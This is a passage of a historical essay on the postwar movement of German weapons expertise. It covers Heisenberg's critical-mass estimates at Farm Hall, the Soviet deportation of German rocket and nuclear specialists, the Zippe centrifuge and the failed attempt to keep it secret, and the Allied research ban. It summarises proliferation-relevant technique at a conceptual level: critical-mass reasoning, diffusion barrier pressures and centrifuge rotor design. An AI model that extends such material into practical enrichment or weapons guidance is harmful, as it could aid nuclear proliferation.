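The detention had little legal basis beyond the men's nationality. They were not charged with a crime, and "guest" is not a legal status. Britain had interned enemy aliens throughout the war, and there was still no peace treaty, although the fighting in Europe was over. Four enemy aliens went to court in Britain late in the war or just after, and all of them lost. The American army applied its rules for captured Germans to the party. General Eisenhower had forbidden special treatment for such captives after newspapers reported how comfortably Hermann Göring was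 living, so in Belgium the professors got prisoner-of-war rations until Rittner found ways round the order.

The British relied heavily on parole. Rittner had asked the men to give their word that they would stay within the house and part of the garden. In September Heisenberg threatened to withdraw his parole unless somebody looked after his wife and children, and the others were ready to follow him. Karl Wirtz, an expert on heavy water, privately warned against pushing so far that they would have to carry out the threat. Rittner's deputy stalled by telling them that a decision was close.

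Jones also had microphones installed before the men arrived. German-speaking staff listened in, recorded what seemed useful on reusable metal discs, and translated it into English. They kept about a tenth of what they heard, and no German recordings survive. Groves received the first copy of each report, and the British government kept the transcripts secret until 1992.

### Heisenberg's two estimates

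On 6 August, shortly before dinner, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had reported that an atomic bomb had been dropped. Hahn was distraught, and Rittner calmed him with a lot of alcohol before Hahn told the others. Heisenberg did not believe the news. He suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the American government, and said he could not imagine the Americans having ten tons of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. When Hahn asked why he used to say that 50 kilograms would be enough, Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself.

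A fuller bulletin at nine o'clock removed any doubt. Later that evening Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how large the bomb must be. Each fission releases about two neutrons, which can split two more nuclei, so the number of fissions doubles with every generation. After 80 doublings it reaches about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions and changes direction at random each time. A random walk of 80 steps covers about the square root of 80 times the length of one step, so he calculated that the bomb needed a sphere of uranium with a radius of 54 centimetres, which he estimated would weigh about a ton.

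The arithmetic was wrong, because a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 13 tons. The reasoning was also wrong, because he was not calculating the critical mass, which is the amount of material at which fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface, so that a chain reaction can sustain itself. This does not require most of the neutrons to stay inside for 80 generations. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had worked this out in 1940. Their estimate of 600 grams was far too low, but it persuaded the British, and then the Americans, that a bomb was feasible.

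On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow detainees a lecture in which he correctly balanced neutron production against neutron losses. He now calculated a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres and a critical mass of about 16 kilograms, about one-sixtieth of the figure he had given Hahn. This was a respectable answer, because although a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs 50 to 60 kilograms, a casing that reflects neutrons back into it reduces that considerably.

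Heisenberg had filled the gap in his understanding of the bomb in eight days, but the gap was small. In a February 1942 lecture, he had already told German officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", and that a reactor could produce another explosive, now called plutonium. An anonymous report to the German army that spring put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms. Gottstein thinks this estimate probably came from Heisenberg.

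Gottstein also notes that, according to one account, Heisenberg told a field marshal in June 1942 that a bomb able to destroy London would be about the size of a pineapple. Heisenberg seems to have lacked a proper calculation and any reason to make one. He told Hahn that he had never worked it out because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. As long as he believed that, the critical mass hardly mattered, and without a small estimate of it he had little reason to think harder about separating the uranium. The news from Hiroshima showed that it could be separated.

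Heisenberg's colleagues also made progress that evening on how the Americans had separated the uranium isotopes. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested a vast number of mass spectrographs, machines that separate atoms by weight, and Wirtz bet on repeated diffusion. The Americans had used both methods. Knowing this would not have given the Germans a bomb because, as Harteck remarked, they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Like the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, Heisenberg had shown how quickly able people can deal with the theoretical part of the problem.

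### Whether the Germans had failed or held back

Over dinner on 6 August, before he accepted the news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague and friend, said that if the bomb was easy to make, the Allies must know that the Germans would soon find out how. Later that night he said the Germans had not made it because all the physicists had been against it on principle, and that they would have succeeded if they had wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied that he didn't believe that, but was thankful they had failed.

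Others disagreed with von Weizsäcker too. According to the British report in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Erich Bagge reminded him that leading physicists had said at a meeting in September 1939 that the work must be done. Bagge told Kurt Diebner, who had run the army's nuclear research, that it was absurd for von Weizsäcker to speak for them all. Walther Gerlach, who had administered the project in the last years of the war, went to his room and sobbed like a defeated general.

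By the next morning von Weizsäcker had a tidier account. He said history would record that the Germans had developed the peaceful reactor under Hitler while the Americans and British made "this ghastly weapon of war". In a 1959 letter, von Laue recalled that the group had settled on this account in conversations at the table, with von Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. He had not heard anyone raise an ethical point. Against this account, Bernstein and Cassidy point out that in 1940 von Weizsäcker had suggested to the army, unprompted, that a reactor could breed a new explosive.

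Historians have since interpreted Heisenberg's mistake in opposite ways. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) begins with the two extremes. Paul Lawrence Rose thought Heisenberg misunderstood critical mass throughout the war and would certainly have built a bomb if he had known how. Thomas Powers thought Heisenberg understood it well enough and deliberately killed the project.

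Meyer and Schwarz object to Rose on technical grounds. Heisenberg's report to the army in the winter of 1939–40 has a formula for a uranium sphere with a source of neutrons. The ratio of neutrons leaving the sphere to neutrons supplied by the source is 1/cos(*R*/*l*), where *R* is the radius of the sphere and *l* measures how far neutrons spread in the material. This ratio grows without limit as *R* approaches the critical radius, π*l*/2. Heisenberg was writing about reactors and never applied the result to a bomb, though Meyer and Schwarz think he easily could have.

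Meyer and Schwarz suggest that when Heisenberg told Hahn before nine o'clock that a bomb needed tons of uranium, he was protecting a secret. At his interrogation in May, Goudsmit had let him believe that American physicists had done little nuclear work during the war. He may therefore have thought that German knowledge would be useful in bargaining, and not wanted to reveal it in front of Rittner. Meyer and Schwarz think he simplified the calculation he gave Hahn afterwards because Hahn was a chemist.

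The first half of this is possible, but the second is hard to accept. By then the secret was worthless, and Heisenberg began his explanation by saying "quite honestly" that he had never done the calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he was still hiding a deeper understanding. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg for about twenty years and defends him on most points, thinks Heisenberg had probably just forgotten his old estimate.

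The men probably did not suspect that the British were listening. In July Diebner wondered aloud about microphones, and Heisenberg laughed and said that the British were too old-fashioned for real Gestapo methods. The rest of the transcripts make it unlikely that this was a performance. On the night of 6 August Gerlach warned Hahn that there were things they could not say in front of the two English officers, and went on to say them. If the men had thought the rooms were bugged, they probably would not have accused one another of sabotage or discussed how to use their parole as a threat.

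*Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, as concluding that the two explanations prove that Heisenberg "did not work on a bomb" and that he could have found the missing information if he had tried. Bethe's conclusion seems right and fits the transcripts better than sabotage or incompetence, but it doesn't show what Heisenberg would have done if he had thought a wartime bomb feasible.

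### What detention gained

The British took the ten men back to Germany on 3 January 1946. They could return to research in the British zone, but not at Hechingen, which the French still held. Heisenberg, Hahn and several others went to the university town of Göttingen, and Harteck went back to Hamburg. The Allies banned applied nuclear physics throughout Germany a few months later.

The men had expected restrictions on their research. Heisenberg had written to Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who was trying to help them, that he would rather have a wide field of research under Allied control than a narrow one without it. A joint memorandum in the autumn said that its signatories would accept some restrictions. But Horst Korsching, one of the youngest, told Bagge and Diebner that the main thing was to get home, since in a year nobody would care if they built a reactor.

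Most of the detainees did well after their release, though it took longer than a year. Heisenberg directed the Max Planck Institute for Physics, the successor to his Berlin institute. Bagge helped found a society for nuclear-powered shipping. A correspondent in *More on How Nazi Germany Failed to Develop the Atomic Bomb* earned his doctorate under Heisenberg in 1955 and then worked for Diebner. He remembered little talk of the wartime project at the institute, though Heisenberg proudly displayed a photograph of the Haigerloch reactor outside his office. In 1957 six of the ten detainees, including Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, signed a public declaration that they would take no part in making atomic weapons.

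Farm Hall added little technical information to the papers and equipment that Alsos already had. The recordings were more useful as a guide to what the men might do next. Heisenberg thought they were now bound to the British and Americans and could not go over to the Russians even if they wanted to. Von Weizsäcker said he would prefer to work for neither side. Diebner expected the Russians to take them if they went home. These views would help a government decide whom it could safely release, and the men would hardly have been so frank in an interrogation.

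Detention kept these ten away from Soviet and French recruiters for most of a year, when there was no settled plan for German science and they had no laboratories to return to. But about a hundred scientists had worked on the German project, and the CIA later complained that the Russians had taken many of the leading nuclear specialists from among the others. Heisenberg would probably have made little difference to the first Soviet bomb, because Khariton's designers already had Fuchs's description of the American one. Harteck might have been a greater loss to the West, because his group in Hamburg had worked on centrifuges for separating uranium.

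Detention did not reduce what the scientists knew. They had newspapers, scientific journals and one another's company, and they gave regular lectures to pass the time. While the British held him, Heisenberg made a sound calculation of the critical mass, which by his own account he had never done before.

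## The Soviet deportation of German specialists and what they took home

The Soviet Union began by paying German rocket engineers to work in Germany. When its rocket teams reached Nordhausen in the summer of 1945, the Americans had already taken about a hundred V-2s, and more than 500 leading engineers had surrendered to American forces. In July Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance specialist, set up Institute Rabe in nearby Bleicherode to get the V-2's control system working again with the Germans who were left. He also recruited in the American zone, where his best recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a senior guidance engineer who came over with his family in August after Chertok offered him a bureau of his own.

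By October 1946 the institute had become part of the Zentralwerke, a group of institutes and factories with 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans. Gröttrup was the general director, and Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles, supervised him. This was a good way for the Soviet engineers to acquire tacit knowledge, because they were rebuilding the missile alongside people who had built it before.

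Soviet weapons work in Germany violated the ban that the Soviet Union and its allies had agreed to at Potsdam in August 1945. The work was also close to the border of the western zones, and an engineer who changed his mind could take what he knew across it. Some Soviet officials still opposed moving the Germans east because they did not want to bring competitors into their own country. Stalin decided the matter in April 1946, and in May his government ordered the transfer of about 2,000 specialists by the end of the year.

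### The night of 22 October 1946

Ivan Serov, a secret police general in the Soviet military administration, planned the operation, later known as Osoaviakhim. Two days after elections in the Soviet zone and Berlin, officers with interpreters and armed soldiers woke the specialists in the early hours and told them to pack. Fritz Preikschat, an engineer, found half a dozen men with machine guns in his apartment. They had a key, and when he asked to use the toilet, they first checked it for a way out. One specialist in Dessau had escaped a few hours earlier but could not warn his colleagues because the telephones were off.

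Ninety-two freight trains took the specialists to the Soviet Union, along with their families and in some cases their furniture. The historian Matthias Uhl counts 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives, although some accounts give 2,200 specialists. Only 302 of the specialists were rocket experts, while more than half went to the Soviet aviation ministry to work on aircraft, jet engines and anti-aircraft missiles.

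Two days later the British, with American and French support, complained to the Allied Control Council, the joint body of the four occupiers. The council dropped the subject within a week because its members could not agree whether the Germans had gone voluntarily. The Americans were in a weak position to object because they had ordered whole families out of Saxony and Thuringia the year before.

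In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000), who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons institute, disputes the official Soviet account that all the Germans came willingly and under contract. He rejects it for the mass deportation, which he dates to 21 October. He finds that those who went earlier had mixed motives, including hunger and fear of soldiers. Recruiters promised many of them that they would stay only a year or two.

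### Rocket engineers on an island

The Soviet authorities split up the 198 rocket engineers from the Zentralwerke. They sent 99 to Korolev's institute near Moscow, 23 to the rocket engine designer Valentin Glushko, and the other 76 to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of the capital. The Germans lived better than the people in charge of them. Gröttrup earned 7,000 rubles a month and had a six-room villa and a car with a driver. Chertok, who now supervised the German guidance specialists, earned 3,000 rubles, and his family had two rooms in a shared apartment.

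Thirteen German specialists attended the first Soviet V-2 launches, at Kapustin Yar in October 1947. The first two rockets flew about 200 kilometres but landed 30 and 180 kilometres off target. Two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, played a key part in solving the problem, and all thirteen received bonuses of 15,000 rubles each. Eleven months later, Soviet engineers launched the R-1, a copy of the V-2 made from Soviet materials, with no Germans present.

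By then the Germans were designing missiles that nobody would build. Security rules kept them from seeing Soviet missile designs, so they worked in parallel with Korolev without knowing what he was doing. In June 1947 Gröttrup's group had proposed an improved V-2 called the G-1. The armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, supported it, but Korolev was already developing his own improved version, and some of his engineers had been diverted to work on the Germans' calculations. In December 1948 officials reviewed the G-1, paid the group a bonus and stopped most of the work.

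Ustinov came to the island the following April and asked for a missile that could carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres. The Germans designed the G-4, a cone-shaped rocket that steered by swivelling its engine and needed no fins. Korolev and Ustinov visited in October to learn what they could from the work, and the project went no further. By 1951 most of the Germans spent their days playing sports, gardening and reading, although young Soviet engineers still came to them for training. Glushko had sent his group home by September 1950. The others left in stages between December 1951 and November 1953, after a period away from sensitive tasks.

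Historians disagree about how much the Soviet rocket programme owed to the German specialists. Chertok insisted that the R-7, which launched the first satellite in 1957, had no German "birthmarks". The German historian Olaf Przybilski has pointed to similarities between later Soviet rockets and the studies from Gorodomlya. In *Challenge to Apollo*, his history of the Soviet space programme, Asif Siddiqi considers the Germans an essential catalyst in 1945 and 1946, when they saved the Soviets a great deal of time in mastering the V-2, but finds that they had little influence after 1947.

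Siddiqi's dividing line seems about right for missiles as a whole, though a little early for engines, where Glushko went on using German ideas for raising thrust. A few Germans, including Hoch, also moved to Moscow in 1950 to work on guidance for anti-aircraft missiles. Uhl's description of the G-4 shows that the group still had original ideas in 1949, but not that those ideas influenced Soviet designs. The similarities Przybilski found are weak evidence of influence, because two capable teams that both started from the V-2 would have reached some of the same solutions independently. But Soviet engineers could read everything the Germans wrote and told them nothing in return, so any borrowing would have left little trace.

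### The nuclear specialists

German help lasted longer and went further in the atomic programme, which had begun collecting specialists a year and a half before Osoaviakhim. In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, put his deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin in charge of finding German nuclear scientists. According to Oleynikov, close to 40 Soviet physicists went to Germany that spring, some in colonels' uniforms, when the only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff.

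Some of the Germans wanted to go. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had separated isotopes of neon in 1932, thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he left for Moscow, believing he would sign an agreement there. Ten minutes after he left home, nearly 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his laboratory, and at the airfield an interpreter asked why he had not brought his children. Nikolaus Riehl, chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main uranium producer, went with two Soviet "colonels" for what was supposed to be a few days of talks in Berlin, but he was away for ten years.

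Beria told von Ardenne to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne thought that anyone who built one would never see Germany again, so he proposed that his institute enrich uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians. The committee agreed after half an hour. Von Ardenne and Hertz each got an institute in a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where they also employed scientists from prisoner-of-war camps. Refusing to work was dangerous. In 1948 two physicists at another site declared a strike after their two-year contracts ran out. One of them received 25 years in labour camps and essentially disappeared.

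Uranium may have been the most valuable thing the Soviets took from Germany. In May 1945 their laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, and the search teams brought back some 300 tons of uranium compounds. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the Americans had tried to prevent this by bombing the Auer plant because it lay in the future Soviet zone. The Soviet team still found nearly 100 tons of uranium oxide there.

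Riehl's group turned this material into pure metal at a plant in Elektrostal, east of Moscow. They took one important purification step from the official American history of the bomb project, published in August 1945. By mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of metal a month. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimates that the group probably brought Soviet metal production forward by 6 to 12 months.

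The Germans near Sukhumi contributed most to isotope separation, mainly by gaseous diffusion. This method pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so each barrier enriches the gas a little. The pores must be no wider than roughly the distance a molecule travels before hitting another. That distance shrinks as pressure rises, so finer pores allow the same plant to run at higher pressure and process more gas.

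The first Soviet barriers were flat plates that worked at pressures of 20 to 30 millimetres of mercury. German teams developed tubular ones that worked at up to 50, which could raise a plant's capacity by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist, made his by mixing nickel with clove oil, squeezing the paste into tubes and baking them. In a rival design by Peter Thiessen, a physical chemist, workers sprayed nickel powder on fine mesh by hand, which Zavenyagin derided as "artisanship". The second Soviet diffusion plant used tubular barriers and an instrument for measuring enrichment that a member of Hertz's institute had designed.

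When the first plant started up in 1948 and produced no enriched uranium, the Soviet managers called in Hertz, Thiessen and Heinz Barwich, a theorist from Hertz's institute, for more than a month. Thiessen and a Soviet colleague worked out how to protect the inside of the machines against corrosion. Even then the plant reached only 75 percent uranium-235, short of the 90 percent the designers wanted, and the Soviets finished the enrichment with their own electromagnetic separators.

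None of this extended to the weapon itself. According to the CIA, the Soviets usually set up two groups on each problem, one mixed and one all Soviet, and passed data from the Germans to their own people but rarely the other way. Oleynikov concludes that German resources, including uranium and equipment, saved the Soviet programme up to five years. That is probably too high. It fits an American forecast that the Soviets would need ten years, but Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, thought the German uranium had saved one year. The work on isotope separation came too late to affect the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium.

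### Steenbeck and Zippe's centrifuge

A smaller group at von Ardenne's institute worked on centrifuges under Max Steenbeck, a physicist and former Siemens director. Steenbeck had been in a prison camp in Poznań until he wrote to the secret police about his scientific background. When he arrived near Moscow, he was so weak that his hosts fed him cream. In the summer of 1946, Gernot Zippe joined him from another camp as an experimenter. Zippe was an Austrian physicist who had studied in Vienna and worked on radar and aircraft during the war.

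A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The physics was well known, but a rotor can easily shake itself apart at full speed, as Iran's engineers later found. The American bomb project backed centrifuges heavily at first but gave them up in 1944 after repeated breakdowns. An earlier Soviet machine had steel walls 5 millimetres thick and weighed nearly a ton.

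Steenbeck first imagined a thin tube ten metres long that would enrich uranium to weapons grade in a single step. He and Zippe started with two metres and worked down to a tube 25 centimetres long with a wall 0.15 millimetres thick. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes the three changes that, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, made the centrifuge practical. The rotor stood on the tip of a needle, so there was almost no friction. Loose bearings with weak damping let it settle around its own centre of mass and stop vibrating. An electromagnetic field turned it, as in an electric motor.

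On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with an ultimatum that the project would end if the group could not separate uranium by 1 April. They succeeded on 21 March. Two years later, hearing that the diffusion plant could not reach 90 percent enrichment, Steenbeck wrote to Beria to suggest finishing the enrichment with centrifuges. At the meeting that followed, he also asked for fixed-term contracts for his staff, and Zippe signed his in November 1950.

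Zippe did not get home for another six years. In 1952 the work moved to a factory in Leningrad, where he experimented with short centrifuges for two more years. He then spent two years in Kiev, doing no secret work. Sinjov, the engineer who led the Soviet side in Leningrad, later claimed that the German design had been impractical, that his own team had made the remaining improvements, and that Zippe had stolen the credit. Neither man was a neutral witness, but if Sinjov was even partly right, Zippe took home Soviet know-how as well as his own.

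### Returnees as intelligence sources

In the late 1940s Britain and the United States started an intelligence programme called DRAGON to identify the German scientists in the Soviet atomic project and find out when they would return. According to the National Security Archive, American officials classed Barwich as a "DRAGON" in a report of a conversation with him.

To prepare for the German nuclear specialists' return, the Soviets assembled most of them at Sukhumi in the autumn of 1952, took them off all classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group reached Germany in March 1955, after about two and a half years of "cooling off". The CIA believed the Germans could have kept contributing substantially if the Soviets had brought them fully into the military programme. The Soviets apparently decided that the security risk was too great.

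The returnees nevertheless gave the CIA a detailed picture of the places where they had worked. Its analysts wrote supplements on five institutes and compiled a list of the Soviet staff, which included physicists, glassblowers, bookkeepers and secret police escorts. But the analysts could learn little from isolated witnesses about what had become of the Germans' work. The analysts reported that a German-designed heavy water plant at Norilsk had increased Soviet capacity so much that the Soviets were considering two large new reactors. But according to Oleynikov, impure ammonia filled the plant with foam. The plant ran irregularly and at great expense until the Soviets closed it in 1962.

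The analysts also left the centrifuge out of their summary of the main German contributions, perhaps partly because of the kind of witness they had. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a 1955 interview with Kaiblinger, a returned prisoner who was probably a machinist. He drew a centrifuge for the CIA and named Zippe, but he had seen little progress. He recalled one of the Germans saying that nobody could expect the system to work on an industrial scale.

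Zippe corrected that impression himself. Early in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington for a full briefing. In 1958 the commission hired him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. He had left the Soviet Union without notes, but he rebuilt the machine from memory in about two years. The Soviet policy of keeping Germans away from sensitive work before sending them home could do little to limit what Zippe knew, because he had done the sensitive work himself.

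### The attempt to make the centrifuge secret

At first the commission did not treat Zippe's work as secret, and anyone could read his Virginia reports, which included diagrams and photographs. By early 1960 its officials had realized what the machine could do. Union Carbide, a contractor, found in a study that a small, hidden centrifuge plant for a few weapons would not be too difficult to build. It would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for a diffusion plant. According to the Wilson Center's *The History of the Gas Centrifuge and Its Role in Nuclear Proliferation*, the commission then told Zippe he could continue on a classified basis or leave the country. He did not want to do secret weapons-related research, so he went back to West Germany and worked on centrifuges there.

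Classifying American centrifuge work would have achieved little while West Germany and the Netherlands were still publishing theirs, so in July 1960 American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to argue for secrecy. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes the result as a gentlemen's agreement among the four governments to classify new developments. The West Germans, who had renounced nuclear weapons, worried that secret research would look like a bomb programme. They were furious when a trade newsletter reported the talks within weeks, but they still went ahead with classification.

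Few of the people involved expected much from the attempt to control the secret. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge researcher, thought it came a bit late. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that control might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". When a senator asked how secret the technology could be if the Russians already had it, McCone agreed that the question was fair.

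The best argument for secrecy was about tacit knowledge. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, pointed out that the Germans had published a great deal of theory but not the practical know-how, which he said might be the key. The commission's head of classification made a similar point about Brazil, which had bought three German laboratory centrifuges. When Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really unable to copy machines it had bought, the official said Brazil could not copy them because they were hard to make and the Brazilians did not know how.

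The United States tightly restricted centrifuge information at home. By late 1966, only 495 Americans were cleared for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than half a million for nuclear weapons.

The understanding failed in the Netherlands, where A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm involved in Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he stole centrifuge designs for Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says he also took parts and a list of component manufacturers, and calls him "a brilliant shopper, trade expediter and salesman, not a great technologist". Pakistan built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta with equipment bought abroad, and Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

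British, Dutch and German engineers worked on the centrifuge for some fifteen years after Zippe left Virginia, so the link between Steenbeck's laboratory and Kahuta is indirect. Some of the machines that Khan's network later sold followed Dutch designs for a longer type of centrifuge. Khan also needed much more than one scientist could remember. He had drawings, as well as a list of suppliers that let him buy components Pakistan could not yet make.

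### How much depended on Zippe

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, keeping Zippe in Kiev or Virginia would only have delayed the spread of the centrifuge. Kemp studied about twenty national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. The machine stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved, and by his account the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s.

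In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. He says the plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and cost perhaps $20 million. After Zippe left Virginia, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts themselves and had a working set of connected centrifuges within 15 months.

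However, that team started from Zippe's results, which is the main weakness in using such cases to play down his importance. Kemp shows that Zippe's three improvements relied on engineering that was already old in 1940. The American bomb project had the money and technology to make them, as well as a leading centrifuge expert, but still missed them. Building a centrifuge from a working design is much easier than finding the design. After 1960 anyone could read Zippe's reports, and Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists later did.

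In 1964, Union Carbide's engineers estimated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a small secret centrifuge plant on its own, but five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. For a country such as Brazil or India, the figures were about nine years and seven. A country with little industry would need foreign advisers and equipment. These forecasts suggest that good information could save a capable country two or three years at the time. The Dutch and West Germans also had their own programmes, so Zippe's return probably sped up the spread of the centrifuge rather than causing it.

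Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that one barrier remains, because a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He said Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own institutions. Libya, one of Khan's customers, had access to designs and equipment that Steenbeck and Zippe had to invent in captivity, but it lacked an organization that could use them.

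## The ban on weapons research in Germany and the engineers who went abroad

After the First World War, the victors tried to control where German military experts could work as well as what Germany could build. Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919) barred Germany from sending any military, naval or air mission abroad. Germany also had to stop its citizens from leaving to join or help train a foreign army, navy or air service. The Allies promised not to enlist Germans or hire them as instructors, although France could keep recruiting for the Foreign Legion.

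Article 179 covered soldiers and people who taught soldiers, but not people who designed weapons. Article 168 closed every arms factory and design office that the Allies had not approved, and article 172 made Germany disclose how it had manufactured its explosives and poison gases. Germany therefore had to hand over some of its explicit knowledge, but nothing in article 179 kept an engineer who lost his job from taking his skill abroad.

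The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build submarines but did not bar its engineers from working abroad. In 1922, German shipyards set up an office in The Hague, where German engineers designed submarines for foreign navies. A boat they designed for Finland became the model for the first U-boats Germany built under Hitler. The treaty did bar Germans from helping to train foreign armies, but retired German officers were advising Chiang Kai-shek's army in China by the late 1920s.

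### What Law No. 25 banned

On 29 April 1946 the commanders of the four powers that had occupied Germany since 1945 signed Control Council Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which treated applied and fundamental research differently. Applied research meant turning scientific knowledge to industrial use or developing it as far as a pilot plant. The law prohibited applied research that was mainly military, as well as applied research on any subject listed in Schedule A, which included applied nuclear physics, applied aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rocket and jet propulsion, gas turbines and shipbuilding.

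The law restricted fundamental research much less, prohibiting it only if it was mainly military or needed equipment so large or unusual that it would also be valuable for military work. A physicist could therefore publish on the theory of the nucleus but not build a reactor. Laboratories needed a licence from the commander of their zone and had to report to him every four months.

Article VI required laboratories to register all their research and technical staff and to remove senior officials and scientists who had been more than nominally active in the Nazi Party or its affiliates. But it added that past work on weapons "shall not, in itself, be regarded as ground for dismissal or other punishment".

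The law banned weapons research but did not bar the people who had done it from other research. A rocket engineer with a clean political record could stay in research if he changed his subject, while a botanist who had been an active Nazi could lose his post. This was probably sensible, because a large part of German science and industry had done war work, and punishing everyone involved would have driven many capable people to whoever would hire them with the fewest questions. The occupiers were also hiring weapons designers themselves, so they could hardly treat weapons work as an offence.

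A court could punish forbidden work with up to five years in prison or up to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases with hard labour for life or the death penalty. It could also dissolve the laboratory and confiscate its property. However, the Soviet Union was employing Germans on the V-2 in its own zone when it signed the law, and it went on employing them there until October.

The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) catalogues, in almost 500 pages, the reports that laboratories in the American zone and the American sector of Berlin submitted between 1946 and 1948. Each laboratory filed a register of its staff and a personal form for each person. The catalogue includes Clara Helene Ahnert of Berlin, who was researching fingernail preparations; a botanist who hoped to extract potash and cellulose from papyrus; and Justus Petri, a physicist whose one-man laboratory covered theoretical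 atomic physics and meteorology. The CIA noted that it had no biographical data for most of the staff of Berlin's materials testing office.

A register like this tracked harmless chemists better than weapons designers because it recorded people who worked in licensed laboratories. An expert on rocket engines who had no permitted research to do would have no laboratory to register him, so he might not appear in it, even though he was the sort of person most likely to be looking for work abroad.

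### Argentina and Brazil

The law applied only in Germany, so people in the banned fields had a good reason to leave. Kurt Tank had designed the Fw 190, one of the best German fighters of the war, for the Focke-Wulf company. Applied aerodynamics was on Schedule A, so he could not do this work in Germany. After talks with British and Soviet officials failed, he travelled to Argentina in 1947 on a passport in another name, and dozens of former colleagues joined him. They built a jet fighter, the Pulqui II, for President Juan Perón. It first flew in 1950 but never went into series production. The group broke up when a coup removed Perón in 1955, and Tank moved to India, where he designed that country's first jet fighter.

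Tank had also recommended Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist he knew, to Perón. Richter said he could produce energy by controlled nuclear fusion, and Perón paid for a laboratory on an island in a Patagonian lake. In March 1951 Perón announced that Richter had succeeded. Argentine scientists who inspected the laboratory the following year found no sign of fusion, and the government closed it. Perón had no physicist he trusted to check Richter's claims before he paid for the laboratory, a common difficulty for governments that have to import expertise.

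Argentina got no usable weapon from either man, but the Allied ban had little to do with that. In Tank's case, the ban had helped supply a foreign government with an experienced design team.

Foreigners also came to Germany to learn. Burr describes how Brazil's National Research Council, under Admiral Álvaro Alberto, sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about gas centrifuges from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on them during the war. The team travelled in secret because its work broke the occupation's rules. A political officer at the American embassy in Brazil reported the mission in June 1954, when Zippe was still in the Soviet Union. Accounts differ on whether the British or the CIA discovered the scheme, and nobody has established what the chemists learned.

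At the same time, the Brazilians openly asked to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm, Sartorius. Alberto and Groth took the request to James Conant, the American high commissioner, and assured him that Brazil did not intend to build a bomb. The machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one. The State Department nevertheless decided that the sale was "contrary to U.S. interests", and in November the Allied board that supervised German industry refused it. Washington did not want the Brazilians to know it was behind the refusal.

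The Allies delayed the delivery of Brazil's centrifuges for the rest of the occupation of Germany, which ended in May 1955, and for another year or two after that. By 1960 an American official described the machines as slightly obsolete, so the delay may have had some value.

### Egypt's rocket team

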